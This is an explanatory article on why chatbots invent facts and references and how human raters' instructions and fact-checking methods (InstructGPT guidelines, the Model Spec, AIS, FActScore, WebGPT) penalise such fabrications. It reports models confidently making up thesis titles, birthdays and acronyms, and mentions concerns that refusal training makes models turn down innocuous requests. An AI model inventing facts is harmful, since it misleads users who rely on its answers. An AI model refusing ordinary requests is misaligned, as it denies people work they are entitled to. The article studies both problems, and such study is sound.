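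Such a program cannot be calibrated in their sense, and post-training does make chatbots less calibrated. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning. But an overconfident model is also miscalibrated, so a large $\delta$ allows a low error rate but doesn't guarantee it. Whether post-training moves a model toward abstaining or toward overconfidence depends on what it rewards, and most tests of language models give no credit for abstaining.

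Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that every model will hallucinate, however well trained. Their first proof lists all possible models and all possible questions, then defines the correct answers so that the first model is wrong on the first question, the second model on the second, and so on. They also claim in a further theorem that each model fails on infinitely many questions, but the formula in the proof again pairs each model with only one. The proof could be repaired by pairing each model with infinitely many questions. The paper also uses the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. No program can solve it for every case, so no language model can either.

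These arguments don't establish much about birthdays or references. In the first, the correct answers are chosen only to contradict the models on the list, so it gives no error rate for questions people ask. In the halting proof, the model may only answer yes or no. If it could also say "I don't know", it could avoid every false answer by leaving some questions unanswered. Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge this choice, writing that refusing "reveals incompleteness", whereas any attempt to answer leads to hallucination. They show that no model can answer everything correctly, which Kalai and colleagues don't dispute.

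A more practical objection is that a model that abstains too often is less useful. In IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations*, Kate Soule, who manages IBM's Granite models, says that a model that answers "I don't know" to everything is not very useful. Santosh Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, warns that changing pretraining to penalize "I don't know" less than a wrong prediction might have other undesirable effects. Kalai and colleagues also cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

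Another criticism concerns the meaning of "error". An earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala treated a statement as a fact if the source of the training documents could produce it. *Innovation* (2026) notes that this definition ignores truth in the ordinary sense. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. This criticism applies less to the 2025 bound, which sorts statements into valid and false ones beforehand and requires only that the training text be valid. A true statement missing from the text can therefore still count as valid.

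### How a familiar name can switch off a refusal

To abstain when it should, a model needs some internal sign of what it doesn't know. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such signs in two sizes of Google's open model Gemma 2 and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

The researchers tested the models on recorded facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. Then they examined the model's internal activity at the last token of each name using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses the activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared how often each feature was active on known and unknown names. Some features, mostly in the middle layers,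 were active almost exclusively on one kind of name, and the best of them worked for all four types of entity.

In the smallest model, one feature responded to LeBron James, Michael Jordan and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". Another responded to "Turquoise Submarine", to the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and to Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The researchers also checked the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The features for unknown names were more active on these titles, and the features for known names were less active.

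A feature could go along with ignorance without affecting the answer, so the researchers also changed the features directly. They added a multiple of one feature to the model's activity,

$$x^{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d,$$

where $x$ is the activity, $d$ the feature's direction and $\alpha$ the strength of the push. They did this at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's question. On 100 questions about unknown entities, boosting the "unknown" feature made the smallest chat model refuse almost every time. It could even make the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. When the researchers removed that direction from the model's weights, refusals fell sharply.

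Boosting the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly overall. In one example, however, the unaltered model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, while the boosted model made up facts about him.

The push was about twice as strong as the model's normal activity in those layers, so the boosting experiments are a better guide to what the feature can do than to what it does in ordinary use. The removal experiment is stronger evidence because it shows that the unaltered model relied on that direction for many of its refusals. Both effects were weaker in the two larger models, which are still small by current standards, so the newest chatbots may not work the same way.

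Ferrando and colleagues also looked at how a model recalls a fact. Early parts of the network gather the pieces of a name at its last token. Attention heads in later parts then carry facts from that token to the place where the answer begins. The "unknown" feature weakens these heads' attention to the name, so less information about it reaches the answer.

The autoencoders had learned their features from the base model, before any chat training, yet the same features controlled refusals in the chat model. Pretraining had apparently taught the model to distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and chat training then taught it to refuse when a name was unfamiliar. This fits the statistical account, because even if a base model has a usable signal of its own ignorance, pretraining gives it no reason to abstain more often than its training text does.

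In 2025 Anthropic reported a similar arrangement in one of its Claude models. According to Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say "I don't know"?* (2026), a circuit that produces "I don't know" was on by default, and a signal for known names switched it off. Sometimes a familiar name triggered this signal even though the model lacked the answer, and the model then made one up.

The question about Kalai's dissertation illustrates how a misfire could work, though neither study traced that answer. The name "Adam Kalai" appears on many computer science papers, so the signal for a known name would come on and suppress the refusal. The title of his thesis is much rarer in the training text than his name, so the model would retrieve little or nothing. But it would already have begun an answer, and it could use other information about him, such as his field and university, to generate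 a title that suits a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon. ChatGPT's answer did combine the right university with a plausible but non-existent title.

If this is right, the risky questions are about people and works whose names the model recognizes but about which it has learned little. An entirely unfamiliar name is more likely to get a refusal. The recognition signal also depends on the question containing a name, and requests for references often don't. "Give me 20 papers on body dysmorphic disorder" uses only familiar words, so it wouldn't activate a feature for unknown names, and the model invents names later, as it writes the list. That may be one reason most models in the 26-model test almost never declined, though the test didn't examine the models' internals.

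### What fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning on example answers can teach a model to answer even when it doesn't know the answer. The raters who wrote answers for InstructGPT, for instance, could use facts that the base model had never learned. A model trained to imitate such answers may learn the new facts, but it may also learn a general habit of giving definite answers without the information to support them.

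In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues tested how fine-tuning on new facts affects hallucination. According to Kalai and colleagues' summary, it can lower the hallucination rate at first and raise it later. The rise suggests that adding correct facts to the training examples can make other answers worse, though it doesn't by itself prove that the model has learned a habit of guessing.

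Fine-tuning can either add to fabrication or reduce it, depending on what the examples and rewards favour. Google's report on Gemma 2, which Ferrando and colleagues quote, found that examples encouraging refusals improved the model's factuality scores. Kalai and colleagues say that learning from human preferences reduces some errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) studied what models do when they run out of facts in *From Loops to Oops*. They worked mainly with open models from the Pythia, Llama and OLMo families, and asked for lists with more items than there were correct answers. One prompt began "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", followed by the number 1 to start the list. There are only five correct answers, so a model that continues past five has to repeat itself or make something up.

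Weak models mostly repeated themselves, while stronger ones invented more. The same shift appeared as a single model, Pythia-6.9B, was trained. After 2 to 4 billion tokens of training text, it mainly repeated earlier items, and with more training it gave both more correct answers and more false ones. Tuning models to follow instructions usually had a similar effect. Llama 3 70B was an exception. It gave fewer items of every kind and often stopped early or changed the subject, but about the same share of its items was false.

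The researchers also asked for works by people who don't exist, such as 25 manga drawn by "Haru Tanemura". Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters filled about 15% of their lists with invented titles, and larger ones over 30%. None of them abstained. The larger models are worse for users in this respect, because an invented title is harder to recognize as a fault than a repeated line. Choosing words with more randomness, a common remedy for repetition, also increased hallucination.

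These prompts state a false premise and leave no obvious place to object to it, so the rates don't apply to ordinary questions. The models are also old, and the most outdated finding is that they kept inventing even after Ivgi and colleagues showed them examples of how to abstain. In Naboulsi's later experiments, open models fabricated far less when the prompt allowed them to abstain, and Claude Opus 4.8 declined about half of the requests in the 26-model test.

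### Why the answer is a name and not a vague phrase

The prompt about the Olympic rings requires a colour after every number, and ordinary writing has similar patterns. Almost every sentence that begins "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on" continues with a date. Pretraining teaches this pattern well, but a model may not learn the date itself. It then gives nearly all its probability to dates and almost none to "sometime in autumn".

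Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* gives the example of a blank after "my friend Mr." Anyone can tell that a surname belongs there, but not which one, so the best guess is a common name such as Smith. The essay adds that training rewards correct guesses and doesn't punish wrong ones, which isn't quite right for pretraining. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. If a date is treated as one word, a model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates gets a penalty of 5.9. A model that puts 99% on a single wrong date and spreads the rest evenly over the others gets a penalty of 10.5.

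Pretraining therefore discourages unwarranted confidence, but the reader can't see the model's probabilities. The model has to pick one date to write the sentence, and "3 July" looks the same whether its probability was 99% or 1 in 365. On the next attempt, the model may pick 15 June. This would explain why DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays, each as definite as the others.

A reference has several fields, and a model can fill each with something typical of the research area even when no real paper combines them. Biographies also require specific details. Wikipedia's article on Harrison Ford gives his date of birth directly after his name, and a model that imitates this format for an obscure person has to produce a date within the first few words.

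Newer chatbots fill such slots too. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three of them what "PGGB" stands for. GPT-5 gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings, and DeepSeek gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Both answers are wrong, though they have the right initials. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which doesn't match the letters.

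The format of an answer explains what an invented detail looks like better than it explains why models invent one. Kalai and colleagues warn against blaming hallucination on sentence openings that the model can't complete truthfully, since their bound doesn't depend on writing one word at a time. There also isn't always a natural way to express uncertainty. For example, people don't write that they are "1/365 certain" of a birthday. A human writer who doesn't know the date would usually leave it out or look it up, and the finished text that a model learns from shows little sign of either.

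## What do the written instructions tell raters to penalise?

Pretraining does little to discourage a model from inventing details such as a person's birthday. Raters can discourage it by preferring answers without invented details, but much depends on their instructions. Some developers have defined truthfulness for their raters and explained when it outweighs helpfulness, while others have only asked which answer the rater finds more useful. Developers tend to keep their current manuals confidential, so the public examples are mostly several years old or undated.

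### How OpenAI defined truthfulness for InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues published excerpts from the instructions they gave the raters who evaluated InstructGPT. Raters had to judge whether each answer was helpful, truthful and harmless. By the researchers' definition, a truthful answer contains accurate information and doesn't mislead the user. They gave examples of what a model should avoid:

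- making up details in a summary, or in any other task where the answer should use only the supplied text
- stating something clearly false about the world, such as that Hillary Clinton has served time in prison
- giving misleading information, or information of doubtful authenticity

The instructions give an example of a misleading answer in which a user asks why Clinton went to jail and the model replies, "It's not totally clear." This sounds cautious, but it accepts the false premise, which the model should correct. Raters therefore can't treat every expression of doubt as honest.

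The definition covers whether statements are true, not whether the model is honest. Ouyang and colleagues point out that measuring honesty would mean comparing an answer with the model's "belief" about the correct answer, and they had no way to infer such beliefs.

Raters also filled in a form for each answer, with a quality score from 1 to 7 and eleven yes/no labels. One label was "Hallucination", and others covered problems such as harmful advice and sexual content. The researchers use "hallucination" only for information made up in closed-domain tasks, and raters classified just 11.8% of the test prompts as closed-domain. A question about the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation isn't closed-domain, so an invented title would be untruthful but wouldn't count as a hallucination. Because the label is yes/no, it is also the same for one wrong date as for five imaginary court cases.

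The reward model was not trained on the label, so a flagged invention affected it only if the rater also ranked the answer lower.

### Helpfulness first or truth first

An answer can be useful and partly false, so raters also needed a rule for weighing one quality against the other. For the final evaluation of InstructGPT, the researchers told them that truthfulness and harmlessness matter more than helpfulness in most tasks. A rater should still prefer the more helpful answer if three conditions all hold:

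- it is much more helpful than the other answer
- it is only slightly less truthful or harmless
- the task is not in a high-stakes area such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice

If two answers are about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, raters should give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the user, or mark a tie if it isn't clear which one that is. In borderline cases, they should ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who is trying to help them.

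All three conditions must hold, so usefulness cannot excuse an invented precedent in legal advice. In other areas, much depends on the word "slightly", which the researchers left to the rater's judgement. A rater may consider one invented expert in a list of twenty a slight error, though a user who tries to contact that person would not.

This rule applied only to the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues had raters put helpfulness above both truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the training data. They wrote that truthfulness and harmlessness are "what we really care about", but that prioritising them in training would require difficult design decisions, which they left for future work. One difficulty is that different uses carry different risks, so developers would probably want to adjust what a model refuses for each use. Another is that a model trained to refuse some requests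 might start refusing innocuous ones.

Those concerns are reasonable, but they meant that raters ranked the answers that trained the reward model under one rule and graded the finished chatbot under nearly the opposite one. The researchers also revised the instructions during the project, so the training rankings may not all follow the same version.

### Shorter instructions

*Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023) gives raters a simpler task. They read a prompt and two answers, then compare the answers on a slider that runs from 1 (the first is much better) to 8 (the second is much better). "Better" means more helpful, which Lambert defines as "whatever answer you personally find more useful".

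Lambert lists two faults that can make an answer unhelpful. The chatbot may say it can do the task but not do it, or it may answer with a conversation between a human and an AI that nobody requested. He also asks raters to watch for answers that break off mid-sentence. He doesn't list false claims or invented sources among the faults, even though he drew partly on the InstructGPT instructions.

A rater can still penalise an invention under these instructions, since a false title isn't useful to someone who knows it is false. But nothing in them prompts the rater to look for inventions. Lambert suggests "some light research" when the topic is unfamiliar, such as a conversation between Harry Potter characters the rater has never heard of. That research would help the rater follow the answer but need not include checking its individual claims.

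Raters may also skip unfamiliar topics. This is sensible, since they would otherwise have to guess, but it could give the reward model fewer of the most informative comparisons, because inventions seem to be more common on obscure topics, as in GPT-4o's psychiatric references.

The slider has no midpoint, so a rater who thinks the answers are equally good must choose 4 or 5, which records a slight preference for one of them. If developers train only on which side the rater chose, a slight preference of 4 counts as much as a strong preference of 1.

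Mercor, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, has an undated template called *Example RLHF guidelines*. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind InstructGPT.) Raters following the template rank answers by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, in that order. Mercor defines an accurate answer as one that is correct, doesn't mislead and includes all relevant information. An "I don't know" contains no errors but leaves out the information the user wanted, so it could rank lower on accuracy as well as on helpfulness.

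Two features of the template could help expose inventions. Raters explain each ranking in writing, including any trade-offs, so a developer can learn that a rater noticed an invented title and preferred the answer anyway. In one version, raters also write their own prompts about subjects they know well, which should make false references easier to recognize. However, Mercor asks them to avoid yes/no questions and overly specific ones. A question about the title of one person's thesis would probably count as too specific, even though "I don't know" can be the best answer to such a question.

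### OpenAI's description of a good answer

OpenAI also publishes the Model Spec, a long description of how its models should behave. It isn't a manual for raters, but in the first draft, *Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI planned to use it as guidelines for researchers and raters, and based parts of it on internal documentation for this kind of training. The company also hoped that models could learn from it directly. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a formal framework for model behaviour. Such a framework sets out the answer a chatbot should give, but a rater also needs to know how long to spend on a search and what to do if it finds nothing.

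The Spec is a target that models don't always meet. On its alignment blog, OpenAI reports compliance of 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking in its own tests. Those figures cover the whole document, including tone and personality, so they don't measure factual accuracy.

The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) ranks the possible outcomes of a factual question. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Saying "I don't know" therefore ranks above inventing a title, even with a hedge. A right answer also ranks lower when it is hedged, which discourages adding "I'm not sure" to everything.

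A ranking doesn't specify how much worse one outcome is than the next, and that determines when a model should guess. Suppose a confident right answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0 and a confident wrong answer costs $k$ points. If the model is right with probability $p$, answering gains points on average only if

$$p - k(1-p) > 0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{k}{1+k}.$$

If $k$ is 1, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If $k$ is 9, the threshold rises to 90%. Both values fit OpenAI's ranking. The company's rule of thumb is that a model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should affect what the user does, especially when the model is less certain or a mistake could do more damage.

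OpenAI also wants models to leave out details that are both uncertain and inessential. A short biography of Kalai, for example, could omit the title of his thesis. If a figure is necessary but uncertain, the model should round it or give a range. When asked how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age, it may reply "over 100" or "100-150", but OpenAI marks "127 species" as a violation. OpenAI doesn't discuss in the example whether 127 might be correct, so it apparently objects to precision that the model can't justify.

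The examples don't always follow the ranking. For a hard mathematics problem, OpenAI gives the same grade, "minor issues", whether the model tries several approaches and says it failed, or offers a wrong solution but flags a doubtful assumption. Under the ranking, admitting failure should get the better grade. A model that replies "This question is too hard for me" without trying gets a "violation", the same grade as a confident wrong solution. OpenAI therefore seems to value abstention mainly after a real attempt. A rater who sees only the final answer may have trouble telling whether the model tried.

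OpenAI revised the document in August 2026. The update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). It also removed guidance written for older models, so some of the October examples may no longer apply.

### An invented title against "I don't know"

None of the instructions above goes as far as a veto, a rule under which any answer with a fabrication loses to any answer without one. Suppose a user asks for the title of Kalai's dissertation. One chatbot gives the title DeepSeek invented, "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", and the other replies, "I don't know." The table shows which answer a rater would probably prefer under each rule.

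| What the rater has done | Helpfulness first | InstructGPT's evaluation rule | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not checked the title | Invented title | Invented title | Invented title |
| Searched and found no such thesis | Could go either way | "I don't know" | Depends on how the developer treats unverified claims |
| Found the real title | "I don't know" | "I don't know" | "I don't know" |

A rater who doesn't check will probably prefer the invented title under every rule, including the veto, because it looks like a correct answer and the rater has no evidence that it was fabricated. A rater who finds the real title should prefer "I don't know" under every rule, because a wrong title doesn't help the user. This is least certain under the helpfulness-first rule, since a rater might give the invented title some credit for attempting an answer.

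The rules differ more when a rater searches for a title given in an answer and finds nothing. The InstructGPT evaluation instructions tell raters to mark down information of doubtful authenticity, which favours answering "I don't know". A rule that rejects only proven fabrications would allow the title, but one that rejects anything unconfirmed would not.

The instructions also differ on how to treat a fabrication in an otherwise good answer. Suppose a user asks for an introduction to Kalai's work that mentions his thesis. One chatbot writes three accurate paragraphs but invents the thesis title, while the other says it doesn't know enough about him. A rater who puts helpfulness first would choose the three paragraphs, even after discovering that the title is false. If any fabrication disqualifies an answer, the rater would have to choose the other one. The InstructGPT evaluation rule would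 favour the longer answer, which is much more helpful on a subject that isn't high-stakes, if the invented title makes it only "slightly" less truthful, and two careful raters could disagree about whether it does.

### Vetoes, scores and unverified claims

A veto is easy to state and suits readers who can't tell the invented detail from the real ones, but it has serious drawbacks. It favours empty answers over good ones with a single flaw, which could encourage the excessive refusals that Ouyang's team worried about. It also can't rank two answers that both contain fabrications, so raters would need a second rule for those pairs. At the overall rate in the 26-model test, such pairs would make up about 31% of the total if the two answers were independent.

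A veto also makes definitions matter more. CiteAudit and Naboulsi differ on how to classify a real paper cited with the wrong year, and that difference could decide which answer wins.

Developers can get intermediate results by scoring helpfulness and fabrication separately and then combining them. One simple formula is

$$S = h - \lambda f,$$

where $h$ is a helpfulness score from 1 to 7, $f$ is the number of fabrications and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each. Suppose the three paragraphs about Kalai score 6 for helpfulness and the admission of ignorance scores 2. If $\lambda$ is 3, the longer answer wins by 3 points to 2. If $\lambda$ is 5, it loses by 1 to 2. Any penalty above 6 amounts to a veto, because even the most helpful answer with one fabrication then scores below the least helpful answer without one. Developers could also set different penalties for faults of different severity,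 such as a small one for a wrong year and a large one for a paper that doesn't exist.

Separate scores also let a developer change the penalty later without asking raters to judge the answers again. A ranking alone doesn't allow this, because when a rater prefers an answer that contains an invention, the developer can't tell whether the rater missed the invention or noticed it and decided it didn't matter. However, separate scores take longer to collect, so the same budget covers fewer answers.

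Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, gives a more philosophical argument for separation. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters, who can extend the designers' judgements to new cases, supply independent evidence, or exercise authority as representatives of the wider public. The wording of a question can favour one role over another. A rater answering "Which best fits company policy?" stands in for the designers, while a rater answering "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" provides evidence.

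Whether a dissertation exists is a factual question, and Coyne argues that raters who judge facts typically need some credentials, such as expertise or first-hand knowledge. How heavily an invented title should count against a useful answer is a different kind of question, which the designers could decide themselves or put to a representative group. Raters who give a single overall preference have to settle both questions at once. Coyne's main recommendation is to divide the judgement into separate dimensions and choose the rater role that suits each.

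This also affects how developers should combine judgements. Coyne suggests that majority voting may be defensible for objective facts, because a group of fairly reliable people is more reliable than any one of them. If three raters judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time. But if each rater detects a convincing fake reference only 30% of the time, the majority detects it only 22% of the time. Two raters who didn't look up the reference would usually outvote one who did and couldn't find it. For fabrications, it may be better to follow up a single well-documented objection than to count votes.

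A "cannot verify" option would help developers identify such cases, but neither Lambert's slider nor the InstructGPT form has one. Raters using the slider must express a preference or skip the task, and raters using the form must decide whether the answer contains a hallucination. The added option would let them record that a search found nothing, and the developer could then send the answer to an expert. Raters could also use it to avoid work, so a developer would probably want them to note where they had searched.

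### Hedges, missing sources and placeholders

"I believe the thesis is called 'Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning'" is more modest than stating the title flatly, but it may still mislead. OpenAI gives a similar example in which a user asks for the MD5 hash of the word "gremlin", a 32-character string that a program computes from the word. OpenAI marks "I believe it's" followed by a wrong hash as a violation, though a less serious one than giving the same hash without the hedge. The model should say that it isn't sure and recommend a tool that can compute the hash.

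That seems right, because with about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible hashes, a guess has practically no chance of being correct, and "I believe" suggests a better chance. An invented dissertation title has much the same problem. A hedge is more appropriate for a guess that could easily be right or nearly right, such as "probably in the early 2000s" for the date of Kalai's thesis.

The stakes also affect what counts as a violation. If a user sends a blurred photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for, OpenAI treats "It looks like ibuprofen" as a violation. The model should say that it can't read the label and ask for the name of the medicine.

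True claims without a source are a fault in some tasks but not in others. On a strict reading of the InstructGPT instructions, a rater should penalise a summary for adding a true claim that isn't in the original text. Under the same instructions, an answer to an ordinary question can be truthful without citing anything, so the rater may have to find a source themselves.

OpenAI expects more caution about claims that are hard to verify. A model asked why one company wants to buy another should distinguish what reports suggest from its own speculation and mention that neither company has confirmed the reason. Stating the reason as fact is a violation, and so is replying that it's all speculation. The cautious wording creates a new risk, because "reports suggest" is itself a factual claim. If no such reports exist, the model has replaced an unsupported explanation with an invented source, and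 a rater who rewards the wording without looking for the reports will miss the fabrication.

Common knowledge needs less support. The InstructGPT instructions tell raters to penalise answers that assume context the user didn't give, unless that context is a fact about the world. OpenAI similarly allows a model to state the MD5 hash of "hello" without a hedge, because the hash appears in many programming tutorials, and treats "If I remember correctly" before the right hash as a minor issue. The rule is less clear for summaries. If an article mentions Paris and the summary adds that it is the capital of France, a strict rater would mark this as an addition and a lenient one would ignore it. Developers can avoid this inconsistency by deciding in advance whether raters should penalise such additions.

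Placeholders usually affect how helpful an answer is. The InstructGPT instructions say a polite reply to an email shouldn't claim that the user is busy this time but free next weekend, because the user never mentioned such plans. Leaving a gap for the user to fill would avoid the invention, but it isn't always the best solution. OpenAI marks down a generic Valentine's card that begins "My Dearest [Husband's Name]" because the model should have asked what the user wanted to include. A rater should penalise that card for being generic, not for fabrication.

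The InstructGPT instructions and the Model Spec both allow made-up details when the request calls for them. InstructGPT raters could accept made-up context in an email to Socrates. In the Model Spec, OpenAI approves of a made-up unemployment rate of 2.3%, attributed to a Ministry of Finance, because the user asked for fake statistics for a satirical article.

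## How does a rater check a claim or a source?

Unless the answer is satire, a rater who reads that unemployment is 2.3% has to find out whether anyone published that figure. Published checking procedures differ in detail but usually follow the same order. The rater picks out statements that could be true or false, splits them into small claims, looks for evidence, judges whether the evidence supports each claim, labels it, and combines the labels into a verdict on the answer.

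### One sentence, four claims

Suppose a chatbot writes, "Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2002 and won a university prize for his thesis." Both the sentence and the prize are made up for this example. A rater might record the sentence's four atomic claims like this.

| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Kalai is a computer scientist at OpenAI | His recent papers | Supported |
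| He took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon | The record of his thesis | Supported |
| He took it in 2002 | The same record, which gives 2001 | Contradicted |
| He won a university prize for his thesis | Nothing found | Not enough evidence |

The rater can check everything in this sentence. If the chatbot had added "His work is fascinating" or "Would you like to know more?", the rater would leave that out, because evidence can't show an opinion or a question to be true or false.

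Each claim also has to make sense by itself. To make "in 2002" clear, the rater has to add whose doctorate it refers to. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) met the same problem in *AVERITEC* when they collected 4,568 claims that fact-checking organisations had investigated. One was "we have 21 million unemployed", which nobody can check without knowing the country and date.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues had raters write down their searches as questions and answers, with a link for every answer. To check the prize claim, a rater might ask which prizes Carnegie Mellon gave for theses in 2001 and who won them. Raters averaged about 2.6 questions per claim and marked 4% of the questions as unanswerable. They could follow a journalist's finished fact-check as they worked, which someone rating a chatbot's answer can't do.

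A second rater then reached a verdict from the written questions and answers alone. If the two verdicts differed, new raters repeated the search, and the researchers dropped the claim if raters still disagreed. About 27% of the claims in the final collection needed this second round. The second rater's check exposes verdicts that rest on something the first rater knew or assumed but didn't write down.

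Schlichtkrull and colleagues use four labels for claims: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. These separate the wrong date, which is refuted, from the unconfirmed prize, which lacks enough evidence. A scheme with only "supported" and "unsupported" would give both the same label. The fourth label also covers claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out context.

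The simplest way to combine the labels is to take the share of claims with support, which is two out of four here, or 50%. The score depends on how the rater splits the sentence. If "a computer scientist" and "at OpenAI" count as separate claims, three out of five have support and the score is 60%. The sentence fails either way under a rule that requires support for every claim.

### Two questions about a sentence and its source

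The "According to" test that Rashkin's team proposed is part of a procedure called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). The rater answers two yes/no questions about a piece of model output: whether they can understand all of the information in it, given any earlier conversation, and whether the source supports all of that information.

Raters see the source only after they answer yes to the first question. Rashkin and colleagues found this order crucial because people tend to forgive an unclear sentence when the source fills the gaps. Suppose a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the chatbot replies, "the band was The Beatles." A rater who had an encyclopedia article open might guess what the chatbot meant. Without the article, the rater can't tell which band the reply refers to, so they answer no and stop there.

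Raters apply the second question strictly, answering no if the output changes even a small detail, omits important context or uses misleading wording. They can accept simple inferences, though some need outside knowledge. In one of the researchers' examples, the source lists running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and the output gives the length of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy as 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the rater has to know that those films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times are for the theatrical versions. Careful people can disagree about such cases, so five raters judged each example.

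AIS passes or fails the output as a whole, so the sentence about Kalai fails because of the date and the prize. An AIS percentage covers only the outputs that raters could understand. On a sample of 200 conversational questions, raters understood 43.0% of the replies from a small version of Google's T5 model, and 82.6% of those passed the second question, so about 36% of all the replies passed both.

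In a closed-domain task, the developer can give the rater everything the model was allowed to use. Climate Policy Radar, a non-profit that builds search tools for climate policy documents, shows its raters the query, the answer and the passages the model had, and tells them to judge the answer and not the passages. The raters also record whether the system tried to answer, and can choose a separate option for a refusal that adds some context.

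An open conversation doesn't come with such passages. *LaMDA* (2022), which describes an early Google chatbot, defines groundedness as the extent to which a response contains claims that people can reference and check against a known source. A rater applying this definition would first decide whether a reply makes any claims about the world ("That sounds fun!" doesn't), then look for a known source for each one. A rater who remembers that Kalai studied at Carnegie Mellon would still need a source, because nobody else can check the rater's memory.

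### Scoring a long answer fact by fact

A pass/fail rule is crude for a long answer, which can contain dozens of correct claims and one error. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) therefore count individual claims. They asked three systems of the time for biographies of 183 people and checked the answers against English Wikipedia.

InstructGPT drafted a list of atomic facts for each biography, and human raters revised it, splitting facts in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. Other raters then labelled each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant. These were freelancers who listed fact-checking as their expertise and had passed a two-hour test. For an answer $y$ with a list of atomic facts $A_y$ and a source $C$, the score is

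$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{I}[a \text{ is supported by } C],$$

where the function $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the source supports the fact and 0 if it doesn't. A model's FActScore is the average over the questions it answers.

"Irrelevant" covers facts about the wrong person and facts that depend on an unsupported claim. One biography listed programmes in which the singer Ylona Garcia had appeared. Raters found no support in Wikipedia for her appearance in one of them, so they marked the next fact, that the programme is a television show, as irrelevant. Otherwise the model would have gained credit for a true detail that didn't belong in her biography. Irrelevant facts still lower the score because they count towards the total. For ChatGPT, 50.0% of the labels were supported, 27.5% were not supported, 8.3% were irrelevant and the remaining 14.2% were refusals to answer. Dividing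 50.0 by the 85.8 that aren't refusals gives the published score of 58.3%.

The score excludes refusals, so a model that rarely answers or writes very little can score well. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the share of refusals and the average number of facts alongside the score.

*FActScore* assumes that all facts matter equally, that whether the source supports a fact is not open to debate, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an automated version, keeps these assumptions. Under the first, an invented thesis title in an answer with 30 facts lowers the score by 3.3 points, the same as a wrong middle name. The second failed for Gerhard Fischer, who sold metal detectors but did not invent them. Two raters disagreed over whether he was an inventor, because the title of his Wikipedia article calls him one. The third failed for an ambassador whose term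 began in 2008 according to one Wikipedia passage and in 2009 according to another.

The label "not supported" covers both claims that Wikipedia contradicts and claims that it doesn't mention. To see how often the second kind were true, Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 unsupported claims that ChatGPT had made about little-known people. They found support for three, including the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere, which appeared in Google Books but not in Wikipedia. Because the sample was so small, the true share could be a few percent or more than 20%.

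### When the model supplies the evidence

Most of the effort in checking goes into finding evidence, which a model with a search tool can do itself. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained an OpenAI model to browse the web and collect quotations before writing its answer. When the model quotes a page, the software checks that the words appear there, then records the extract with the page's title and domain name.

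Raters compared two of these answers at a time:

1. They read the question and flagged it if it made no sense.
2. They read the first answer and its references.
3. They rated how trustworthy the references were.
4. They marked each claim for how well the evidence supported it and how relevant it was.
5. They repeated the last three steps for the second answer.
6. They compared the answers on unsupported information, useful information and coherence.
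7. They gave an overall preference.

Nakano and colleagues counted a claim as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. They didn't require raters to do their own research, which they considered difficult and subjective. For the overall preference, they asked raters to consider unsupported information first and whether the answer addressed the question second. InstructGPT's raters used close to the reverse order when they labelled the training data, putting helpfulness first.

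For most of the project, raters could skip the claim-by-claim work in 90% of comparisons, where only the overall preference was required. As with InstructGPT, the reward model learned only from that preference.

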